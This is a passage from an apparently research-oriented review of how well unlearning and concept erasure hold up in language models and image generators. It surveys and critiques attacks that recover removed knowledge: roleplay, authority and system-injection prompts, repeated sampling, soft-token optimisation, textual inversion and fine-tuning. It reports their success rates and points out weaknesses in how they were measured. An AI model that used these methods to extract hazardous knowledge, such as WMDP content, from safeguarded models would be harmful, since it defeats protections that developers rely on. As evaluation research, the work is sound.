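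In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) also recovered everything that was supposed to have been unlearned from the public *Who's Harry Potter* model, just by paraphrasing questions by hand and asking them in a chat format. They suspect that unlearning had fitted the model to one exact question-and-answer format, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly suppresses stock phrasing.

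Chen and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024. Doshi and Stickland recovered unlearned knowledge by putting five worked examples in the prompt. Lynch and colleagues compared eight ways of evaluating unlearning and found that the models' internal representations remained similar. Worked examples, like fine-tuning, can raise a model's score by teaching it the format of the test, so such experiments need a control.

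How well prompting recovers unlearned knowledge depends heavily on the unlearning method. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant Hindi text before a question raised accuracy to 57.3% in a model unlearned with the ELM method. Two other methods, RMU and TAR, resisted the same kind of simple prompt.

All these attackers knew which questions to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* tests an attacker who doesn't, on models that unlearning has trained to refuse. Using only retained data and the model's replies, the attack identified the forgotten person or thing every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. It doesn't recover the answers, but if someone has asked a company to delete their data, the refusals could reveal who made the request.

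### Eight kinds of prompt on TOFU

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares six unlearning methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Two leave the weights unchanged. ICUL adds examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the forgotten question, and SPUL adds trained input vectors that steer the model away from the answer. The other four change the weights. They are NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers).

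When the forget set grew to 10% of the authors, forget quality fell to 0.006 for ICUL and 0.001 for SPUL, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four methods. They used the smallest TOFU task, which has two forgotten authors and 40 questions. Forget quality on that task ranged from 0.765 for RMU to 0.999 for SimNPO, so all four had succeeded by the usual standard.

A second language model wrote the attack prompts and revised the ones that failed. A third, which had trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Of the eight prompt types, roleplay gives the model a persona, authority stresses that the request is legitimate, and system injection imitates instructions from the model's operator. Completion presents an unfinished text for the model to continue. The other four rephrase the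 question. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks:

| Prompt type | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| System injection | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Direct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
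| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The average for the unprotected model was 87.5%, so unlearning seems to have achieved very little. But these rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. In one, the model described the parents of an author it was meant to forget as an architect and a journalist. The reply scored 0.739, although they were a florist and a game developer. Two replies from the RMU model wrongly described another author as a writer on computer programming, and they scored 0.189 and 0.213. The threshold lies between those two scores, so a completely wrong answer can count as remembered. The measure can also miss a leak, as it did with a correct reply that scored 0.190.

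Some answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which his surname suggests. The study reports no success rate for a reference model, so we can't tell how many of the successes were guesses or judging errors. Some leaks were certainly real, because the AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. Guessable questions would also tend to leak regardless of the unlearning method, but the leakage scores of any two methods on the same question and prompt type were only weakly correlated (0.29 at most).

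The high rates for direct questions are odd, since these prompts do little more than ask for the fact. Forget quality and the attack results may differ partly because forget quality is based on the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, while the attack results are based on what it writes. With only 40 questions, a statistical test can also miss a real difference between the unlearned and reference models.

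Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, without any attack. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. German had the highest rate, at 10% for every method, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. For this test, they used a different measure, which counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer. A correct reply in Arabic or Japanese script would score close to zero against a reference answer in English, so the low rates are weak evidence that the facts can't leak in those languages.

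Questioning a model over several turns of one conversation differs from revising a failed prompt, because each question can build on the model's earlier replies. Gupta and colleagues leave such multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Leaks in a model's reasoning

A reasoning model can write the forgotten fact in its intermediate steps and still give a safe final answer. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as removing the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the answer. According to *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), an earlier study, R-TOFU (2025), found that unlearning aimed only at final answers left a good deal of forgotten content in the reasoning. Another, Sleek, used step-by-step reasoning to draw out supposedly erased knowledge.

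Deciding what counts as a leak is harder for reasoning than for answers. For WMDP questions, *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) uses a language model to sort each piece of reasoning into one of four categories, three of which count as failures. One failure category covers reasoning that introduces relevant facts or inferences, even if it never reaches the answer. Reasoning from a model that kept its general knowledge of biology, as intended, could easily fall into that category.

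### Repeated sampling

Most unlearning benchmarks use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Chat services usually sample instead, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. If each reply reveals a fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 100$, this is $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. A fact that appears in one reply out of 50 will probably appear at least once in 100 replies. The attacker still has to recognize it among the wrong answers, which is easier for a password they can try out than for a date of birth.

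Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, asked the *Who's Harry Potter* model 55 questions. It answered 3.6% correctly with ordinary prompting, but when they drew 100 replies to each question, the right answer appeared at least once for 27.8%. The original model scored 34.5% with a single attempt at each question, and would presumably also have scored higher with 100.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, made repeated sampling into a measure of unlearning. Leak@$k$ is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$. They draw $n = 200$ replies to each question and, if $c$ of them leak, estimate the chance of at least one leak in $k$ replies as

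$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ replies picked from the 200 include none of the leaks. Using all 200 gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single batch of $k$.

On TOFU they used a model with one billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and an automatic check of whether a reply implied the correct answer. The results below are for fully random sampling, where the model picks each token in proportion to its probability:

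| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the reference model also rose to 0.622, so most of the NPO model's 0.745 could be luck. A better measure is how much of the original model's lead over the reference model remained after NPO. That share was 31% at one reply and 47% at 128 replies, so repeated sampling does expose more of what survived NPO, but much less than one would infer from the raw scores.

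When asked for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv, the NPO model and the reference model gave the same wrong name under less random sampling. Under more random sampling, at least one of the NPO model's 128 replies contained the right name, while the reference model's answer was still wrong. In an example from MUSE, the models were asked which bus route would replace route 666. The reference model also gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 replies.

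LoUK, a newer method, looks excellent when judged on one reply but comes close to the reference model when judged on 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaked answers to the forget set. RULE's scores are far below the reference model's. A model with no information about the authors would still give some correct answers by chance, so RULE seems to have trained the model to avoid them.

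Sampling settings also affect whether unlearned knowledge leaks. *Temperature* flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and *top-p* limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. On TOFU, raising the temperature had little effect while top-p stayed at 0.2, but raising top-p to 1.0 caused leaks even at a low temperature. An unlikely first token often started the leak, and the model then continued with high confidence, much as Yoon and colleagues' models completed an answer after receiving its opening.

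On WMDP, the RMU model was more likely to choose the right option at least once as the number of draws increased. This is weak evidence of retained knowledge, because random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. When the questions were asked without options, the model's answers also became more revealing with more draws, as graded by a language model. The NPO model leaked nothing in that test, but only because it wrote gibberish.

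### Why a failed prompt attack is weak evidence

When an attack fails, the result applies only to the prompts and number of replies tested. If a fact appears in 1% of a model's replies, a test with 100 replies will miss it 37% of the time. A different prompt may also succeed much more often. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the success rate against AltPO was 45% with multiple-choice prompts and 90% with authority prompts.

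Models can also withstand simple prompts while the knowledge remains in their weights. Models unlearned with RMU resisted the Hindi text and similar prompts, but fine-tuning and optimized prefixes have both recovered much of the hidden knowledge. Results on a small model may also not hold for a larger one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, cites evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to extraction attacks. Shankar and colleagues consider suppressed behaviour an adequate defence against casual users but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works.

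### Input vectors and what they can prove

A language model turns each input token into a vector before processing it. An attacker with the model's weights can feed in any vector directly, then adjust it step by step to make a chosen output more probable. These vectors, often called *soft tokens*, give the attacker far more freedom than words do. Whether a successful attack is evidence about the model depends on the output the attacker chose.

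Schwinn and colleagues tried only to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to answer, and the opening they targeted did not contain the answer. Their best attack produced the right answer at least once for 30.9% of their Harry Potter questions, a recovered share of 88%. It used a single vector for all the questions and also read possible answers from the model's intermediate layers. With only the final layer's output, the score was 25.5% and the recovered share 71%. Both shares overstate the recovery, because the attack had many attempts and the original model had one.

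Schwinn and colleagues also optimized a vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, with a best result of 28.6%. The vector can't have contained the answers to the remaining questions, so this resembles a held-out-facts test. Using 20 vectors instead of one weakened the attack, probably because they fitted the target opening too closely. On TOFU, the attacks raised word overlap with the correct answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5, but Schwinn and colleagues did not compare this with a reference model.

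Chen and colleagues instead optimized the vectors to produce the forgotten answer itself. They counted how many vectors they needed for TOFU answers from Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Model | Average number of vectors |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 |
| Unlearned, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The attack worked just as well on a model that had never been trained on the authors, because the attacker had put the answer into the vectors. One vector was enough to make a model output 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A string of 150 characters drawn from a set of 94 contains just under 1,000 bits of information. An input vector for this model has 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is far more than the string needs.

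Attacks of this kind therefore can't show that a model has retained any knowledge. The result doesn't undermine Schwinn and colleagues' attack in the same way, because the target in their attack did not include the answer.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A person can sometimes work out an unlearned fact from others that the model was allowed to keep. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family in which a model has to unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still answers that Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are both Xavier Ross, anyone who asks both questions can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

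They call unlearning *deep* if it blocks every such deduction. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it lost, $R$ a set of rules such as the one in the example, and $\Omega$ everything that follows from a set of facts under those rules. Unlearning a fact $f$ is deep if

$$f \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\;R).$$

There may be several ways to block the deductions. In the example, the model could forget either the marriage or the father. Wu and colleagues find the minimal set of necessary facts that a method came closest to removing, and measure *recall*, the share of that set that the method removed. They also measure *accuracy*, the share of all other facts that the model kept.

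One dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules. Researchers taught it to four language models, then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent could remove a single fact with little damage, but no method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. With accuracy held at 0.8 or more, the best recall was 0.75, for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. Preventing a model from deducing one fact can mean removing more than ten others. Unlearning damaged the other family relationships more than the biographical facts.

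Deduction differs from the recovery in the earlier experiments because it would also work on a reference model trained on everything except the fact about Camila's child. That model would still contain the facts about the marriage and the father. The deduction is possible because the forget set was too small. Wu and colleagues also count facts that follow logically from the remaining ones, without prompting the models to deduce them.

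*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests models with multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Forgotten knowledge leaked through these questions across six unlearning methods and three models, and it was sometimes easier to recover this way than through single-step questions. A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly because it still stores the forgotten fact or because it deduces the answer from other facts. Only tests on facts that don't follow from anything in the retain set can distinguish the two.

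### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Users can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the model then uses it as if it had never been forgotten. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning". O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models likewise answered biology questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract. These models had never learned most of the material, so their success is not evidence of what training left in the weights.

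For a developer who wants to keep people from using dangerous knowledge, it may matter little whether the model retained that knowledge or got it from the prompt. A chat service that can search the web or read uploaded documents may supply the unlearned text to the model again, and even perfect unlearning would not stop the model from using it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

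## Experiments on image generators

Researchers have used two kinds of test to check Gandikota and colleagues' claim that concept erasure is permanent. In one, they leave the network unchanged after erasure and look for an input that makes it generate the concept. In the other, they train the network further and check whether the concept comes back. Nearly all of these experiments, including some from 2026, use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator released in 2022.

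### Fitting a new word to an erased concept

*Textual inversion* is a technique for adding a new word to a text-to-image model, and people use it to make a model draw a subject they have photographed. The user starts with a few example pictures and a made-up word. At each step, they add a known amount of noise to a picture and have the network predict that noise from a prompt containing the word. They then adjust the word's vector to reduce the error and leave the network's weights alone. The vector they are looking for is

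$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_v, t)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $x_t$ is an example picture $x$ after the addition of noise $\epsilon$ for step $t$, $c_v$ is the prompt with the vector $v$ in place of the made-up word, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) used this technique to attack seven erasure methods. It assumed an attacker who has the weights but can't change them. This assumption is a little artificial, since anyone with the weights could also fine-tune them, but it ensures that whatever the model generates comes either from the weights left after erasure or from the vector.

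Five of the seven methods change the weights: ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not. Ablating Concepts trains the model to draw a substitute whenever the prompt names the concept. Selective Amnesia does much the same while protecting the weights that matter most for other concepts. Forget-Me-Not reduces the network's attention to the concept's name. The other two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer each image away from the concept during generation, without changing the weights.

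In the main test, Pham and colleagues erased ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a golf ball. They fitted each vector to 30 pictures from the web in 1,000 steps, generated 500 images, and counted how many of them an image classifier recognized as the object. The original model scored 77.9% on average when prompted with the objects' names.

| Method | Object's name, after erasure | Fitted vector, after erasure | Recovered share |
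|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 77% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 75% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 55% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 44% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 97% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 103% |

Pham and colleagues recovered essentially all the knowledge suppressed by the two steering methods, which is unsurprising because steering leaves that knowledge in the weights. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both methods, so the researchers had to fit the vector with the steering switched on, which made the vector cancel the steering. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest to defeat, but it can also completely change what a picture shows. Research on steering continues, and *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) relies on it alone. Steering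 can protect a company's service, but someone who has downloaded the model can turn it off.

Pham and colleagues write that their attack fully circumvents all seven methods, but it had some failures that their averages don't show. Against Forget-Me-Not, the attack raised accuracy on parachutes from 2.0% to 93.4% but never produced a recognizable church or springer spaniel. They found that the models on which the attack struggled could also produce poor images for other prompts, so some of these failures may be due to a broken model.

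The attack also recovered faces and painting styles. For the faces of two film stars, a celebrity detector's average accuracy was 91% before erasure, 8% after it, and 66% with fitted vectors. For styles such as Van Gogh's, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a generated picture matched the artist's real work. After erasure, the average rating was 1.31 for pictures prompted with the artist's name and 3.7 for pictures made with a fitted vector.

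### Whether the vector reveals the concept or supplies it

Textual inversion can enable a model to generate subjects that were not in its training data. A fitted vector might therefore supply the concept from the example pictures, much as soft tokens can supply an answer to a language model.

Some results suggest that the fitted vectors supply information themselves. Participants in the style study rated pictures made with fitted vectors higher than the original model's pictures. With Safe Latent Diffusion, a fitted vector produced recognizable garbage trucks 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the original model prompted with the name. A vector fitted to good examples can evidently describe a subject better than its name does, and that advantage is not evidence of what survived erasure.

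Pham and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they used textual inversion to fit vectors for four film characters on the original model. Two of the characters appear often in a large public collection of web images of the kind used for training, and two appear rarely or not at all. The method worked much worse for the second pair. In the other control, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero. Fitting a vector for zero worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

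The second control is the right kind because it uses a real reference model. But Pham and colleagues show both results only as pictures, without scores, so readers can't separate what the vector supplied from what it revealed. Handwritten zeros are also very different from churches and paintings.

They further argue that erasing Van Gogh's style only moved it to a different place among the word vectors, because a vector fitted on the erased model also produces the style in the original model. That may be so, but a vector that described the style from scratch would presumably work in both models too.

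In a later study, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three styles with seven methods, then attacked every model with textual inversion. The attack raised accuracy to 71.2% on models erased with UCE, but accuracy stayed at 0.6% on those erased with gradient ascent. If a vector could supply the whole concept, the attack should have worked on both. But the gradient-ascent model was also worse at drawing other things, so it may have been less able to follow any vector. Together, the controls make it likely that most of the recovery from UCE and ESD came from the weights, but they don't show exactly how much.

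### Adversarial prompts and half-finished pictures

An attacker who can only enter text cannot use a fitted vector. Three tools from 2023 and 2024, Ring-A-Bell, Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, automatically find text prompts that get around erasure. They became the usual benchmarks for new erasure methods, and work from 2026 still cites UnlearnDiffAtk and Prompting4Debugging as standard tests. Text prompts give an attacker much less freedom than vectors do. In tests by Lu and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk raised accuracy on the erased concepts to 26.8% for UCE, compared with 71.2% for fitted vectors.

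Lu and colleagues also tried tests that don't require searching for an input. In one, they added extra random noise to the picture after each step, so that generation could depart from the path set by erasure. In another, they ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and used the model under test for the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives accuracy on other concepts, where higher is better.

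| Method | Name | Fitted vector | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Finish from step 5 | Finish from step 10 | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
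| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The task-vector method first fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the direction opposite to the change from fine-tuning. RECE and STEREO are defences against adversarial inputs.

Fitted vectors recovered the most on average, but no single test recovered all the remaining knowledge. RECE looks strong when tested with UnlearnDiffAtk but weak when tested with fitted vectors. STEREO withstood both, but it still generated the erased concept in a fifth of images when the original model ran the first ten steps. In one case, extra noise made a model generate a church again after fitted vectors and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed.

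The noise test resembles repeated sampling from language models. Image generators can run with no randomness after the starting noise, and Lu and colleagues report that erased concepts almost never appeared in that mode. An ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step raised accuracy to 13% for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. The test's extra noise increased these figures further, but the test keeps the best of several attempts, so a user making a single picture would see the concept less often. A developer who checks a model only without randomness could miss that erased concepts can return.

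Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that enough noise gives any erased concept some chance of returning. This guarantee is weak, because random noise gives almost any picture a tiny chance of appearing, even a picture of something the model has never seen. The measured rates are better evidence that erased concepts can return.

The half-drawn picture, too, may supply the concept being tested, because it comes from a model that still knows the concept and may already contain the outline of a church. The outline alone doesn't force the result, since the gradient-ascent model drew the concept only 3.2% of the time from the same kind of start. A reference model would still be needed to tell how much of UCE's 62.1% came from its own weights. The test also requires the original model, and a person who has that model doesn't need to attack an unlearned one.

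The problem is worse when Lu and colleagues hide part of a picture and have the model fill it in. After every erasure method, a classifier recognized the concept in over 60% of the completed pictures, largely because the pictures included the parts left visible. A more informative score measures how closely the filled-in area alone matches the concept's name. It fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted fitted vectors, could still fill in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

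Rusanovsky and colleagues, whose work Lu and colleagues cite, changed another input by searching for starting noise from which an erased concept reappears.

### Training the network on the erased concept

Pham and colleagues excluded fine-tuning because, with enough example pictures, it is a trivial way to bring a concept back. Liu and Zhang (2025) made it their main test in *Erased or Dormant?*. They erased ten objects and five painting styles with ESD and UCE, then fine-tuned the models in two ways.

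One way was DreamBooth, a popular technique for personalizing an image generator. It trains the network to connect a rare word with a few pictures of a subject, and mixes in pictures of the broader class so that the model doesn't overfit. Liu and Zhang ran it for 500 steps. The other way ran ESD in reverse for about 200 steps. For an erased concept $c$, such as a church, and a more general one $c^*$, such as a building, they trained the network towards

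$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The attack adds back the contribution that ESD subtracts.

| Method | Original | After erasure | DreamBooth | Reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

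For ESD, the recovered share was 63% with DreamBooth and 102% with the reversed method. For UCE, it was 74% with DreamBooth and 59% with the reversed method. Restoring the cassette player took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the concept dormant in the model. Their experiment is too weak to establish this, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects and they had no reference model to show how well it teaches the concept of a church to a network that has never seen one. For chain saws under UCE, the result was 98.5% after DreamBooth and 77.3% in the original model, which looks like DreamBooth teaching the concept rather than recovering it. The reversed method has a different weakness. The paper's notation suggests that the target comes from the original model, although the text describes it as coming from the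 model after erasure. If the notation is right, the attack copies the concept from a model that still has it.

The averages also include both successful and failed erasures. For example, UCE lowered accuracy on golf balls only to 68.5%, and DreamBooth then lowered it further, to 15.0%.

For styles, Liu and Zhang measured how well the pictures matched a text description of the style. The reversed method raised the average score for ESD from 0.093 to 0.217, almost the same as the original model's 0.219. DreamBooth averaged 0.666 and scored 0.971 on Caravaggio, compared with the original model's 0.226 for that style. It is hard to treat scores so far above the original model's as a measure of how much knowledge returned.

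### Return after fine-tuning on other pictures

Fine-tuning on pictures that don't show the erased concept avoids most of these difficulties. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on other subjects of the same kind, as an ordinary user might. For 100 erased celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. For three erased objects (cars, ships and birds), they used a few dozen pictures of things like trout, roses and lobsters. They also erased the film character Iron Man and fine-tuned on other fictional characters. Fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps, using LoRA for most methods and updating all the weights for UCE.

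The figures are the percentages of pictures in which automatic checks found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
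| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

The first five methods fine-tune the network to suppress the concept, and MACE combines fine-tuning with an edit like UCE's.

This is a held-out-facts test for image generators. Portraits of ten people can't teach a network what a hundred other people look like, and pictures of trout can't teach it to draw a car, so the faces and cars that returned must have still been in the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers regained the ability to recognize airplanes after unlearning them in much the same way.

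The celebrity experiment used other celebrities as its "unrelated" subjects, so they were unrelated only in a narrow sense. The fine-tuning and test prompts also shared sentence patterns, such as "a portrait of" followed by a name, so shared wording may have contributed, as in Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiments. The Iron Man experiment suggests that shared wording isn't the whole explanation, because its prompts followed the same patterns, yet with most methods the character returned in only 10% to 13% of pictures.

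Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the return of erased concepts as severe across all tasks for the five fine-tuning methods. However, their figures show a much smaller return for Iron Man, and SalUn had hardly erased the objects. On the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities came back after ESD (29.1% to 92.9%), but Iron Man did not.

In a version of the MACE experiment with ten erased celebrities, the model could draw some of them again after only 20 steps of fine-tuning. Erasing more concepts at once made the return stronger for ESD but made no clear difference for the other methods. In fewer than 1% of pictures, a model drew an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when prompted for an airplane, so users can occasionally see an erased concept without seeking it out.

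The order of the fine-tuning images can also matter. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George and colleagues fine-tuned models first on subjects close to the erased concept, then on more distant ones. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied this procedure in ten stages to models from which golf balls or Van Gogh's style had been erased. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of generated images and a second score came close to the original model's. When ESD-u had been used for the erasure, golf balls were revived after only 50 fine-tuning images and Van Gogh's style at the sixth checkpoint. With ESD-x, golf balls were revived at the fourth checkpoint, but Van Gogh's style never was.

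Aladawi and colleagues suggest that styles take longer to return than objects because they depend on more parts of the network. The comparison covers only one object and one style, which is too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

### Why other pictures might bring a concept back

Suriyakumar and colleagues look for an explanation in a simplified diffusion model whose whole network is a single matrix $W$. Let $C$ be the set of directions that represent the erased concept, and $S$ the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They prove that

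$$\big\lVert P_C\nabla_W L_t\big\rVert_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_S P_C P_S)$$

where $L_t$ is the training loss at step $t$, $P_C$ and $P_S$ are projections onto $C$ and $S$, and $1-\alpha_t$ is larger the more noise the picture contains. The left side measures how hard fine-tuning pushes along the erased directions, and $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between $S$ and $C$. A second bound describes amplification. Where the fine-tuning pictures vary little along an erased direction, the loss is nearly flat, and even a small push can move the weights a long way.

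They conclude that any overlap between the new pictures and the erased concept makes the concept return to some degree. The bound doesn't prove this. Since $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap, a single fine-tuning direction unrelated to the concept makes $\gamma$ zero, and the inequality then holds trivially.

The proof also assumes that erasure was complete, so that $W$ contains nothing along the directions in $C$. A network in that state could learn to use those directions again, but it couldn't learn an actor's face from portraits of other people. A particular face can return only if information about it survived erasure, and the simplified model leaves that information out. The result may explain why fine-tuning disturbs erased directions, but it doesn't explain why the disturbance restores the correct face.

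Fine-tuning on other celebrities raised accuracy for UCE only from 0.1% to 0.4%, but in Pham and colleagues' experiment, fitted vectors raised its accuracy on erased faces from 0% to 62.3%. A developer who ran only the fine-tuning test would wrongly conclude that UCE had removed the face. UCE redirects only the name, and training on pictures of other people does little to reconnect it to the face, whereas a new vector bypasses the name.

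UCE's resistance doesn't seem to depend on which weights the user trains. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole network or only the cross-attention layers that UCE had edited, and the erased celebrities stayed below 1% in both cases.

### Steering away from a concept or losing the ability to draw it

A model that generates a field when prompted for a church may still be able to generate churches. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also generates a coherent picture from a random string of letters. It would therefore still generate a coherent picture of something else if it had lost only the link between the word "church" and images of churches.

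*Guidance-based avoidance* is erasure that only interferes with the model's guidance. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still pushes the model in the same direction as before, but pictures of the erased concept, such as churches, have become so unlikely that the model produces something similar instead.

A model that has lost a concept should draw different replacements from one that only avoids it. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of erasure and compared the replacement pictures. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent substitute, and the pictures moved further from the original concept as erasure grew stronger. ESD produced a wide variety of replacements, much like pictures drawn without a prompt, and stronger erasure had less and less effect. This agrees with the attack results, in which erased concepts were far easier to recover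 from ESD and UCE. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent substitute is not a reliable sign of removal, because a model that only avoids a concept can also produce one.

The distinction also helps explain the results for ESD's two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the rest of the network. A fitted vector recovered about twice as much from ESD-x as from ESD-u, as one would expect if ESD-x mainly breaks the link between the name and the concept. In Aladawi and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, however, both erasures came undone sooner with ESD-u than with ESD-x. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed, so it can undo the change directly.

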